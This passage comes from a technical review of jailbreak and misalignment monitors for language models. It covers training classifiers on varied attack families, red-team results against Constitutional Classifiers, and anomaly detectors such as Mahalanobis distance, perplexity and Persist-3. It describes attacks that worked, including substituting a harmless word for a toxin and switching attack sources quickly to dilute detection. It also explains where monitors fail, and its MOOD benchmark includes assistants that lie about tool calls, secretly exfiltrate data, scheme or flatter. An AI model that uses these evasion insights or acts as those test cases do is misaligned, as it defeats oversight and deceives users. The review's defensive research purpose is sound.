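| Mean of all seven test sets | 24% | 20% | 10% |

The largest gain is on AdvBench, but the attacks there used personas, which were one of the six methods, so the technique was new only to the models trained on a single method. On DAN and JailbreakV, which come from other collections of jailbreaks, the gain over ReNeLLM alone was five or six points. The XSTest result is more surprising, because past-tense attacks succeeded four times as often against the model trained only on that technique as against the mixed model, which had fewer examples of it. The variety of the mixed model's training data may explain this, but so may the way its examples were selected. A disguised request entered the six-method set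 only if it got past Llama 3.1 8B, the model the researchers then trained, and the paper describes no such filter for the other two sets.

The comparison in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a different weakness, because the more varied dataset was also larger. The researchers trained one model on 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak and another on an 80,000-example dataset that added jailbreaks generated by three other methods. The second model better resisted TAP and ReNeLLM, two methods that were in neither dataset. Size alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since in a separate experiment 500 examples gave results close to those of the full dataset. But TAP was not entirely new to the second model, because it closely resembles PAIR, one of the three added methods. Both have an attacker model repeatedly refine a prompt.

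The studies suggest that adding an attack technique to the training data helps most when it resembles the techniques in the test, and that most of the benefit of adding examples comes from the first few hundred or few thousand. The studies are more useful for deciding what a monitor team should test than for predicting how large the effects will be.

One reason is that a chat model has already learned to refuse plain harmful requests, so training can extend that behaviour to disguised requests without teaching the model what harm is. An activation probe on a chat model, or a classifier fine-tuned from one, might benefit in the same way. The result for plain requests in *AttentionSwitch* is therefore most relevant to those monitors, and much less relevant to a small classifier such as BERT, which starts without any refusal training.

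A chat model also has no threshold that a researcher can reset after training. If attacks succeed less often, the model may have become better at recognising them or more likely to refuse in general. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues saw the second effect in Llama 3.1 70B, which, after training on nearly 4,000 examples, refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The refusal rates of the other three models stayed fairly stable. Comparing monitors at a fixed false-positive rate removes this ambiguity, but all attack families must then share one threshold, which could reduce the benefit of training on more families.

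The studies also handle harmless examples differently. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests into their kind of training, but a supervised monitor needs them to learn. The data Cao and colleagues used is closer to what a monitor needs. It contains 22,763 disguised harmful requests and 29,072 harmless ones in similar disguises, so a model can't separate them by the disguise alone.

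### Teaching the monitor what harm is

Attack techniques change faster than the harms attackers want help with. Someone seeking help with a chemical weapon has the same goal whether they use a role-play, a cipher or a technique nobody has tried before. A team can therefore define the harm and train the monitor to recognise it in many forms, without listing every technique.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers follow this approach. Their "constitution" is a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data in four steps:

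1. A language model without refusal training wrote requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Automated transformations translated and paraphrased the examples, changed the system prompt, or applied jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
3. Another model, given descriptions of known jailbreaks, wrote new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones.
4. The researchers added a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers.

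They then fine-tuned one language model to classify prompts and another to classify responses. The response classifier updates its score with each new token (a word or part of a word), so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

Generating examples synthetically changes this choice because each example's label comes from the rule that produced it. More examples therefore take computing time but relatively little human labelling. Transformations also make it easy to add a technique to examples on every topic. Because the researchers transformed harmless examples as well as harmful ones, the monitor could rely less on a translation or cipher as a sign of harm. Technique still affected what the monitor blocked, because the researchers also trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unreadable without the prompt.

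Their scaling experiments come closest to testing depth and breadth on an actual monitor. At a fixed false-positive rate, recall rose substantially with more training data. It also generally rose with the number of transformations in an experiment that used a quarter of the training data, which suggests that variety helps a monitor even without a larger dataset. But the transformations include paraphrases and translations as well as jailbreak techniques, so adding a transformation is not the same as adding an attack family.

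#### Results of the first version

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them were active. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype was too strict to release because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai.

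The most successful attacks mostly avoided looking harmful. Some testers replaced the name of a toxin with a harmless word such as "protein". Others asked for very long answers, which could earn points from the automated grader because they included so much technical detail. None of the successful reports used well-known universal jailbreaks. The testers had moved from disguising harmful requests to asking questions near the boundary between harmful and harmless. A team should expect this shift if its monitor has learned about harm.

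Classifying the response as well as the prompt stopped more attacks. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with only its own refusal training. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the response classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

An improved version, trained on an expanded list of harmless content, raised far fewer false alarms. The researchers tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and transformations not used in the training augmentations. The model blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without them. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

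The 95% is unusually good evidence of performance on new techniques, because the attempts included some entirely new jailbreaks and some designed to beat classifiers. But every attempt asked one of ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject of the constitution, so the test didn't cover unfamiliar harms. The researchers also chose the thresholds that gave the highest recall on their jailbreak dataset within set limits on false positives. If that dataset included the held-out attempts, the 95% may be slightly too high.

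#### What the successor changed

A monitor trained on harm can only catch harm that is visible in what it reads, which is why the scattered-code and substitute-word attacks got past the older pair of classifiers. The exchange classifier that replaced the pair needed no special training data. Cunningham and colleagues applied the classifier they had trained for prompts to the whole exchange. Its success suggests that it had learned something about harmful content that applied beyond prompts.

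Cao and colleagues trained a chat model that applies a similar idea itself. It drafts a short summary of the answer it would give, checks the summary against safety policies, and only then replies or refuses. Disguising a request's purpose often fails at this stage because the summary reveals it. Even the version trained on 63,000 WildJailbreak examples resisted several jailbreak methods better than a model trained conventionally on 262,000 of them, so changing what the model checked seems to have helped more than training on about four times as many examples.

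Cunningham and colleagues also found that adding examples eventually stopped improving their activation probe, so they trained it on about a quarter of their dataset. Attacks succeeded against the best version about 1.4% of the time on roughly 7,000 exchanges from testers whose attempts weren't used in training. Holding out testers prevents the probe from scoring well by memorising one person's style, but two testers can still use the same technique. The probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaging the two did better than either.

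The final system combines the probe and the classifier, and costs about 3.5% as much to run as the older pair. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four. The difference is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the old rate they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Results also depend on who is testing. An earlier cascade did about as well as the exchange classifier in the bounty programme, but outside the programme, experts found universal jailbreaks for the cascade using automated tools and considerable effort.

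A monitor trained to recognize harms instead of attacks still needs training on many kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues compared a chat model trained on two of 14 categories of harm with one trained on all 14. The model trained on two did somewhat better in those categories and worse in the others. A monitor with rules about chemical weapons may catch a new jailbreak that asks about them, but there is little reason to expect it to catch a request for help with fraud. To cover fraud, the team would have to write new rules, generate new examples and check that the monitor still allows ordinary questions about banking.

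## Detecting attacks that resemble nothing in the training data

Attackers will eventually find something outside all the attack families and harms a team trains on, however many there are. A supervised classifier still scores the new attack, but it uses features it learned from other attacks. An anomaly detector needs no examples of the new attack because it measures how much an input differs from its reference data, not whether the input is harmful.

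An input can be unfamiliar without being harmful. A copy of a famous role-play jailbreak is harmful even though it is familiar, while a knitting pattern in an obscure notation is just unusual. A polite letter asking for help with a new kind of fraud is also harmful, but an anomaly detector may give it a low score because it looks so much like ordinary correspondence.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a reference set, allowing for the way the reference points spread out. The squared distance of a point x is

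D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the reference points, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.

Suppose a detector describes each prompt by its length and its number of technical terms, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Longer prompts usually contain more technical terms, so the two features have a correlation of 0.9. For a prompt with features a and b, the formula becomes

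D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

| Prompt | Features (a, b) | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with many technical terms | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| Slightly long, with few technical terms | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 4.47 |

The slightly long prompt is closer to the centre than the long prompt in straight-line distance, but it doesn't fit the usual pattern, so its Mahalanobis distance is more than twice as large. If the features follow a normal distribution, about 12% of reference prompts have a Mahalanobis distance at least as large as the long prompt's, and only about one in 22,000 has one as large as the slightly long prompt's.

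Real detectors usually apply the formula to a language model's activations. The detector in *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks, as the model writes its answer, how far its activations are from those of harmless prompts. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall on MAAD, a benchmark covering seven ways language models can misbehave. However, a distance-based baseline did worse than the trained probe in Fomin's study of 18 datasets.

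Mahalanobis distance can identify an unfamiliar input only if the network's features distinguish it from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether the distance would mark pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task did not require features that separate dogs from cats.

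Irrelevant features also make detection less accurate, because the formula counts unusual values in all of them. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions in the features of larger image networks, the AUC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others. A team can't choose directions this way for an attack that nobody has invented. Language models learn far more varied features than a network trained on three kinds of picture, so the dog result probably overstates the problem for monitors. Still, if a new attack produces the same activations as harmless prompts, no threshold will separate them.

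### Perplexity

Perplexity needs only the text and a language model to score it. For a text of n tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

P is the probability the language model assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

Perplexity filters work well against attacks that add a machine-optimised string of characters. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) cite an earlier finding that nearly 90% of strings made by GCG had a perplexity above 1,000. They then tested a perplexity filter on jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, and it flagged none of the 3,000 test records. The jailbreaks came from a collection of only 100 prompts, but the result is to be expected, because fluent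 text is easy to predict, and so has low perplexity, whatever it asks for.

Perplexity can also be high for harmless reasons, such as a typo. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, an early language model. Changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" raises the perplexity from about 137 to 237, while changing it to "This film is goodd" raises it to 1,045. One typo would matter less in a long prompt, because perplexity averages over the tokens, but many real prompts are short and carelessly typed.

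### Isolation forests

An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest of the data. Each tree in the forest picks a random feature, divides the data at a random value of it, and repeats the process within each part. Unusual points tend to end up alone quickly. In an example in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a normal point takes twelve splits to isolate and an anomaly takes four. The standard score is

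s(x) = 2^(−h(x) / c)

Here h(x) is the average number of splits across the trees, and c is the average for a dataset the size of each tree's sample. With 256 points in each tree, c is about 10.2, so four splits give a score of 0.76 and twelve give 0.44.

*Evaluating Language Model Features for Zero-Shot Time-Series Anomaly Detection Under Isolation Assumption* (2026) explains that the method relies on anomalies being rare and structurally distinct. A popular new jailbreak may not stay rare. If thousands of users try the same jailbreak in one week and a team fits the forest to that week's traffic, those prompts form a dense cluster that takes many splits to break up, so the forest scores them as normal.

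Fitting the forest only to prompts known to be harmless avoids this. MTK, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, works this way. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it turns a prompt into features. At each layer of the chat model, MTK ranks its harmful and harmless reference prompts by how close they are to the new prompt, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless ones. An isolation forest learns what this series of ranks looks like for harmless prompts. MTK never trains on jailbreaks, but it will miss an attack whose ranks look like those of a harmless prompt.

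### Which data count as familiar

Most anomaly detectors for language models use harmless prompts as their reference data. An alarm then means that the input is unlike ordinary use. It could be a known attack, a new attack or a harmless oddity such as a prompt in Swahili. The choice of reference prompts strongly affects how many harmless oddities the detector flags.

Zhang and colleagues chose a quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts because they sound dangerous, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, MTK flagged only 2% of these lookalikes and caught 95% of GCG attacks. The researchers also added lookalikes to the training data of seven other detectors, most of which are not anomaly detectors. False alarms on lookalikes fell for all seven, but recall fell for six, in one case from 73% to 41%. Training a detector to treat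 more prompts as harmless can therefore make it miss attacks that resemble the added prompts.

Some detectors use known attacks as well as harmless inputs as reference data. *Revisiting JBShield* contrasts JailDAM, which models only harmless inputs, with RCS, which compares an input's distance from harmless data with its distance from malicious data. This comparison helps with unusual but harmless prompts, which may still be closer to the harmless data. But a new attack far from both sets could be closer to either one, so RCS lacks some of the independence from known attacks that makes anomaly detection attractive.

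A detector fitted only to known attacks flags inputs that don't resemble any of them. It would also flag nearly all harmless traffic, since a request for a pasta recipe doesn't resemble a jailbreak. It is therefore useful only on inputs that a team already has reason to think are attacks, where it can be used to spot new kinds of attack.

### Comparing a stream of attacks with every known source

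*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* presents Persist-3, a detector of this kind. It reads a stream of attack prompts and tests whether any known source could have produced them. A source is one attack method used against one chat model. A change from one known source to another shouldn't raise an alarm.

The detector takes the chat model's activations for each prompt and compresses them to at most 32 numbers. It then calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance from each known source, using that source's own mean and covariance. Distances from different sources aren't directly comparable, because some sources are more varied than others, so the detector converts each distance to a p-value:

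pₖ(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts from source k at least as far out as x) / (nₖ + 1)

The nₖ calibration prompts are examples of source k that were not used to calculate the source's mean and covariance. If there are 99 of them and two are at least as far out as the new prompt, the p-value is 3/100, or 0.03. A small p-value is evidence that the prompt did not come from source k. The detector measures this evidence as −log pₖ, which is 3.5 here. For prompts that do come from source k, this value averages about 1.

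A single odd prompt is weak evidence, so Persist-3 averages the evidence against each known source over the last ten prompts. The smallest average belongs to the source that fits those prompts best. If even that average is above the threshold, no single known source fits them. Persist-3 raises an alarm when the smallest average is above the threshold at three consecutive steps.

This invented example has two known sources, A and B, and uses the researchers' threshold of 2.386 for short streams. Each prompt from A gives evidence of 1 against A and 4 against B, and each prompt from B gives the reverse. Each prompt from a new source gives 3.5 against A and 3 against B. When the attacker changes method, the last ten prompts have all come from A.

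| Prompts since the change | New source: average against A | New source: average against B | New source: smaller average | Change to B: average against A | Change to B: average against B | Change to B: smaller average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.80 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.50 | **2.50** |
| 6 | 2.50 | 3.40 | **2.50** | 2.80 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
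| 7 | 2.75 | 3.30 | **2.75** | 3.10 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 3.20 | **3.00** | 3.40 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Numbers in bold are above the threshold. With the new source, the smaller average exceeds the threshold after the sixth, seventh and eighth prompts, so under the three-step rule the alarm comes at the eighth. After a change to B, the smaller average exceeds the threshold only once, when the window holds five prompts from each source and neither source fits all ten, so the rule prevents a false alarm.

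The detector could instead take the minimum evidence for each prompt and then average. That would avoid the brief crossing after a change to B, because every prompt fits A or B. But it would also make the detector more likely to miss a new attack if some of its prompts looked like A and others like B. In the researchers' comparison, the detector caught 45.2% of new sources when it averaged first and 40.0% when it took the minimum first.

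The three-step rule also improves detection, even though it makes alarms harder to raise. It removes most chance crossings, so the researchers could lower the threshold without exceeding their limits on false alarms. On short streams, the detection rate was 0.207 when one crossing was enough to raise an alarm, 0.467 with three and 0.521 with four. The average delay rose from 7.8 prompts with one crossing to 10.0 with four.

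### Recent evidence or the whole history

The researchers compared Persist-3 with SR-DKW, a detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. At each prompt, SR-DKW takes the largest p-value across the known sources, after adding a margin for calibration error, and updates a running total:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × (1 + λ(1 − 2pₜ))

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly each p-value affects the total. If λ is 0.5 and pₜ is 0.3 for every prompt, which is only slightly unusual, each update multiplies by 1.2, and the total reaches about 55,000 after 50 prompts. If pₜ were 0.5 every time, the total would be only 50. Persist-3 would never raise an alarm on the prompts with pₜ = 0.3, because −log 0.3 is 1.2, well below its threshold.

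The main test used eleven attack methods, four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and two collections of harmful requests. The researchers held out one method at a time and built streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched halfway through from a known source to the held-out one. They set the thresholds using known sources only, so that at most 1% of validation streams from a single known source and at most 5% of those that switched between known sources raised an alarm.

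| Detector | New sources detected | False alarms when the source changed to another known one |
|---|---|---|
| Persist-3 | 0.458 | 0.6% |
| SR-DKW | 0.648 | 0.3% |
| SR-DKW limited to the last ten prompts | 0.377 | 0.3% |

Neither Persist-3 nor the full SR-DKW raised a false alarm on any of the 1,835 streams from a single known source. The 95% intervals for their detection rates are wide (0.335 to 0.627 for Persist-3 and 0.490 to 0.793 for SR-DKW), mainly because there were only eleven methods to hold out. But both detectors were tested on the same streams, and SR-DKW lost much of its power when limited to ten prompts, so accumulating evidence probably helps.

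One drawback of SR-DKW is that prompts from an old source can affect its total indefinitely, whereas they soon stop affecting Persist-3, whose decision depends only on the last 12 prompts. SR-DKW's false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the length of the stream. In a separate test with fixed thresholds, the researchers took streams from a single known source and lengthened them from 40 prompts to 1,000. The share of streams with a false alarm rose from 0.05% to 1% for Persist-3, and from zero to 14.8% for SR-DKW. A team that uses SR-DKW should therefore calibrate it on streams as long as the ones it will monitor, or reset the total regularly.

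### New attacks that look like old ones

Both detectors missed many of the held-out methods, and distance from the nearest known source predicts which ones Persist-3 missed. For each held-out method, the researchers averaged the evidence against every known source, took the smallest average and subtracted the threshold. Across the eleven methods, this margin correlated at 0.98 with Persist-3's detection rate.

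Such a high correlation is partly to be expected, because the margin is calculated from the same evidence and threshold that trigger the alarm. It still confirms that the nearest known source matters, even if an attack is far from all the others. According to the theory, the number of prompts needed to guarantee a given detection rate grows with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number.

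Some of the misses may also be reasonable. The eleven methods include both PAIR and its close relative TAP, so a detector trained on PAIR could fail to flag TAP because TAP isn't very new. The worrying case is a method that produces familiar activations but still gets past the classifier, and an average detection rate can't show how often that happens.

### What the detectors add to a guardrail

To test the practical benefit, the researchers replayed recorded attack streams through two existing guardrails, MTK and Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The guardrail judged each prompt as usual, while Persist-3 or SR-DKW watched the stream. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in that stream for stricter review. The streams contained 1,729 attacks that had originally succeeded against Llama-2, and these are the average shares that each system stopped:

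| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points required extra interventions on 8% to 16% of the prompts in streams with a new source. For every 100 extra interventions, the system stopped five to eight attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Adding an alarm could only raise these figures, because it never cancels a block by the guardrail. The useful comparison is with another alarm that sends equally many prompts for review. The researchers tried an alarm based on the guardrail's own risk score, averaged over ten prompts, and it stopped no additional attacks. But they held it to stricter limits. On validation streams that changed between known sources, the risk-score alarm was limited to raising alarms 5% of the time, while Persist-3 raised them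 10.3% of the time. The result therefore doesn't establish that looking for new sources is better than watching for a run of suspicious prompts.

The replay also counted every reviewed attack as stopped, and the recorded attackers couldn't change tactics after an alarm. Real gains would be smaller if reviewers missed some attacks or attackers moved to new accounts.

### Separate streams and stable attackers

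Every prompt in these experiments was an attack, so the results don't measure false alarms on harmless users. Before using the detector, a team would also have to separate attacks from the rest of its traffic. If it uses its classifier to do this, the attacks that the classifier misses never reach the detector. If it instead sends everything from a suspicious account, the account's harmless prompts may look like a new source. The team could avoid this by monitoring only accounts already confirmed as abusive, but it would learn nothing about new attackers.

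The method also assumes that an attacker keeps using one source for a while. In a stress test on shorter streams, the researchers alternated between known and new sources. Persist-3 detected 45% of the new segments when each lasted 12 prompts, but only 8% when each lasted three, because prompts from known sources kept lowering the averages. It still raised an alarm during at least one new segment in 61% of the streams with three-prompt segments, so fast switching did not hide the attacker completely. Switching quickly among only known sources caused false alarms in 61% of streams when the source changed every five prompts.

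Even with a stable attacker, Persist-3 took about nine prompts on average to detect the new sources it caught on short streams. That may be soon enough to stop someone who is still refining an attack, but not someone whose jailbreak works the first time.

### Unusual is not the same as malicious

The standing objection to anomaly detection comes from network security. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had proposed so many anomaly detectors for network intrusions while network operators used so few. One reason they gave was that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training data than at finding new things. Another was that normal traffic varies so much that harmless anomalies are common. They also described a "semantic gap": the detector flags unusual activity, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack.

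The objection has a simple mathematical form. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input x is an attack:

odds of attack = [P(x | attack) / P(x | harmless)] × [P(attack) / P(harmless)]

A detector fitted to harmless traffic estimates only P(x | harmless). Suppose that one harmless prompt in 100,000 is a pasted log from a weather station, but only one attack in a million looks like that. An anomaly detector may flag such a log because it is rare, but these logs are ten times rarer among attacks than among harmless prompts, so seeing one should make the team less suspicious. The odds that the log is an attack are much lower still because attacks are a tiny share of real traffic.

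Li and colleagues make a similar argument about anomaly detection in general, and show that a more accurate model of the familiar data can make detection worse. In their simplest example, familiar data have an average of 0 and unfamiliar data an average of 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar data scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual. A wrong model centred far below zero does better, because it scores higher values as more unusual, and the unfamiliar data tend to be higher. A team can't tell which errors would help without knowing how new attacks will differ from the familiar data.

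An alarm can trigger a review instead of a block. If a detector flags 0.1% of a million conversations, blocking them would stop 1,000 conversations, nearly all of them harmless. A person or a more capable classifier could better judge which ones are harmful. Suppose each review costs $2, so the team spends $2,000 and finds two attacks. That would be a lot to spend on two more copies of a known jailbreak, but probably worth it for the first examples of a new family.

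This reply works only if the reviewer can recognise the attack. Sending the conversation back to the classifier that missed it achieves little, and a slow review may come after the model has answered. Reviewers also need to know what to look for, which they can't learn from a Mahalanobis distance of 4.47. The p-values in Persist-3 are more helpful because they identify the closest known source, so a reviewer can compare the new prompts with examples from it.

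The objection is weaker when a team runs a detector only on confirmed attacks. The team already knows those prompts are malicious, so a false alarm leads it to spend some time studying a familiar attack rather than block a harmless user.

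## Combining a classifier with an anomaly detector

A classifier and an anomaly detector tend to miss different attacks, so a team can run both. On its own, an anomaly detector usually raises too many false alarms. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built one using only safe English prompts. When set to catch 95% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, it also flagged 45% of the safe prompts. They suggest using such a detector for clear outliers and leaving borderline cases to a method that can reason about intent.

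Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested a simpler combination that adds the two scores. Using their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), they compared it with two other remedies for failures missing from the training data: training the classifier on more kinds of failure, and building it from a larger language model.

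### A training set with known gaps

Released monitors are hard to test on something new because developers train them on vast safety datasets. Even if researchers found a new kind of failure, developers would probably train the next monitors on it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on a narrow set of 85,164 conversations, so that they knew what it left out. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with an AI assistant. One language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each answer was.

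The benchmark has seven test sets of failures that the researchers kept out of training. Only one, with 583 of the 10,235 conversations, consists of jailbreaks. In the other six, the model itself misbehaves, for example by lying about a failed tool call. The jailbreak results are therefore the most relevant to a misuse monitor, and an average over all seven sets is a poor measure of how well a monitor detects attacks.

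To check that the failures were absent from the training data, the researchers used a language model to search a sample of it for each one. The model flagged jailbreaks in 2.9% of the conversations and attempts by the assistant to control the user in 7.8%. The researchers attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. Even so, the classifier did best on the test set of controlling behavior, which may be the least new of the seven.

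### Adding the two scores

The combined score for a conversation x is

S(x) = S_classifier(x) + λ × S_anomaly(x)

The weight λ is needed because the classifier and the anomaly detector produce scores on different scales. Mahalanobis distances in the study typically ranged from 50 to 100, while the classifier's scores were much smaller. When the researchers used two anomaly detectors, they normalised the detectors' scores and averaged them to get S_anomaly.

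Suppose that λ is 0.2, and that flagging 1% of familiar safe conversations requires a threshold of 2 for the classifier alone and 16.5 for the combined score. In this invented example, a jailbreak written in a simple cipher might have a classifier score of 0.5 and a distance of 90. The classifier alone misses it, but the jailbreak's combined score is 0.5 + 0.2 × 90 = 18.5, so the combined monitor flags it. The table compares this jailbreak with four other conversations.

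| Conversation | Classifier score | Distance | Combined score | Classifier alone | Combined monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak in a cipher | 0.5 | 90 | 18.5 | Missed | Flagged |
| Familiar kind of harm | 3 | 70 | 17 | Flagged | Flagged |
| Lie about a failed tool call | −4 | 75 | 11 | Missed | Missed |
| Ordinary safe question | −4 | 60 | 8 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Harmless joke in Swahili | −3 | 100 | 17 | Allowed | Flagged |

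Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false-positive rate. Suppose recall is 90% when λ is 0, 91% when it is 0.1, 90% when it is 0.2 and 87% when it is 0.3. If these are the only options, the rule selects 0.2. At 0.3, unusual safe conversations raise the threshold so much that the monitor misses more of the familiar unsafe conversations than it does at 0.

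This rule needs no examples of unseen failures, so researchers can choose the weight without using the test sets. But it also uses no unfamiliar harmless conversations, so it would not penalize a larger weight that made the monitor flag every harmless conversation in Swahili.

### What the detectors caught

The main results are for classifiers built from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The researchers combined them with a Mahalanobis detector and a perplexity detector, both fitted to the safe training conversations. These are the recall figures at a 1% false-positive rate:

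| Test set | What happens | Classifier alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user disguises a harmful request | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | The assistant lies about a failed or nonexistent tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly uses a tool, for instance to send out private data | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 0.6% |
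| Scheming | The assistant plans harm and tries to avoid detection | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | The assistant subtly pushes the user towards harmful actions | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The paper reports that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include familiar unsafe conversations, of which each monitor caught about 91%. Over the seven unseen sets alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

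The gain on jailbreaks is by far the largest, at about 138 more conversations out of 583, which is too many to be explained by chance in the sample. However, the benchmark has only one figure for all jailbreaks, so we can't tell which attack families the detectors helped with. Some of the conversations may also contain no harmful answer. In one published example, the user asks in code how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and the assistant replies with a general description of how such systems work. Flagging this conversation is still useful, because the user was attempting misuse.

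The gain may be smaller at stricter thresholds. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raised average recall only from 33.7% to 35.5%. Some deployed systems are much stricter, such as Cunningham and colleagues' system, which flagged 0.05% of traffic. MOOD can't test a monitor at that rate, because only about one of its 2,160 familiar safe conversations would score above the threshold.

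The researchers also used the test sets to choose a version of the Mahalanobis detector. The detector can use activations from the classifier or from the original language model, and from the last token or all tokens combined. They compared six versions on the unseen failures and kept the best, which gave an average recall of 44.8% when combined with the classifier. The other five gave 39.3% to 40.6%, barely above the 38.8% of the classifier alone. The chosen version also improved classifiers built from five other language models by 2.6 to 7.6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be pure luck. But those tests used the same seven sets, and a team choosing without them might have picked a worse version.

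### Failures that nearly every monitor missed

No method in the main comparison caught even 15% of the conversations in the two tool-deception sets or the insecure-code set. On its own, the classifier caught 0.6% of the lies about missing tools, so it flagged those conversations less often than familiar safe ones. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and the assistant's reports of them were safe, so the classifier seems to have learned that conversations about tool calls are harmless.

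The perplexity detector did badly on these sets because it averages over the whole conversation. A lie such as "your playlist has been created" is ordinary text, and only the error message before it shows that it is false. Extreme flattery contains many improbable words, so it raises the average much more.

The Mahalanobis results are harder to explain. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a classifier built from Qwen2.5 32B and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. The tool-deception and insecure-code sets were far from this line, and the detector produced its largest relative gains on them, but recall had started near zero. Recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%, a smaller relative gain. A conversation can therefore have unusual activations and still get a combined score too low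 to raise an alarm.

### Why five classifiers were no better than one

The researchers also tried an ensemble of five classifiers, which used the highest of the five scores. They hoped the classifiers would score unfamiliar conversations differently, so at least one would give a new failure a high score. Average recall was 37.1%, slightly below the single classifier's 38.8%. The five scores were highly correlated, so the classifiers mostly missed the same conversations. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of safe conversations, which pushes the threshold up.

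Cunningham and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Combining an activation probe with a classifier gave much larger gains than combining two classifiers of different sizes, which helped only modestly. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's, although both were trained on the same data. They chose the weight for each pair by its results on the test set, so their figures probably make every combination look slightly better than it is. MOOD's weighting rule avoids this problem.

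Asking a language model for a rating worked worse than either kind of detector. Feng and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions and had them rate how well each conversation followed a written set of principles. The Gemma 2 9B version had an average recall of 18.2%, and the versions built from the other five models caught nothing. The models had given some safe conversations very bad ratings, so the threshold had to be extremely strict. The Gemma 2 9B model's rating of its own uncertainty was more useful, and adding it to the classifier's score raised average recall to 41.2%.

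### Testing whether variety itself helps

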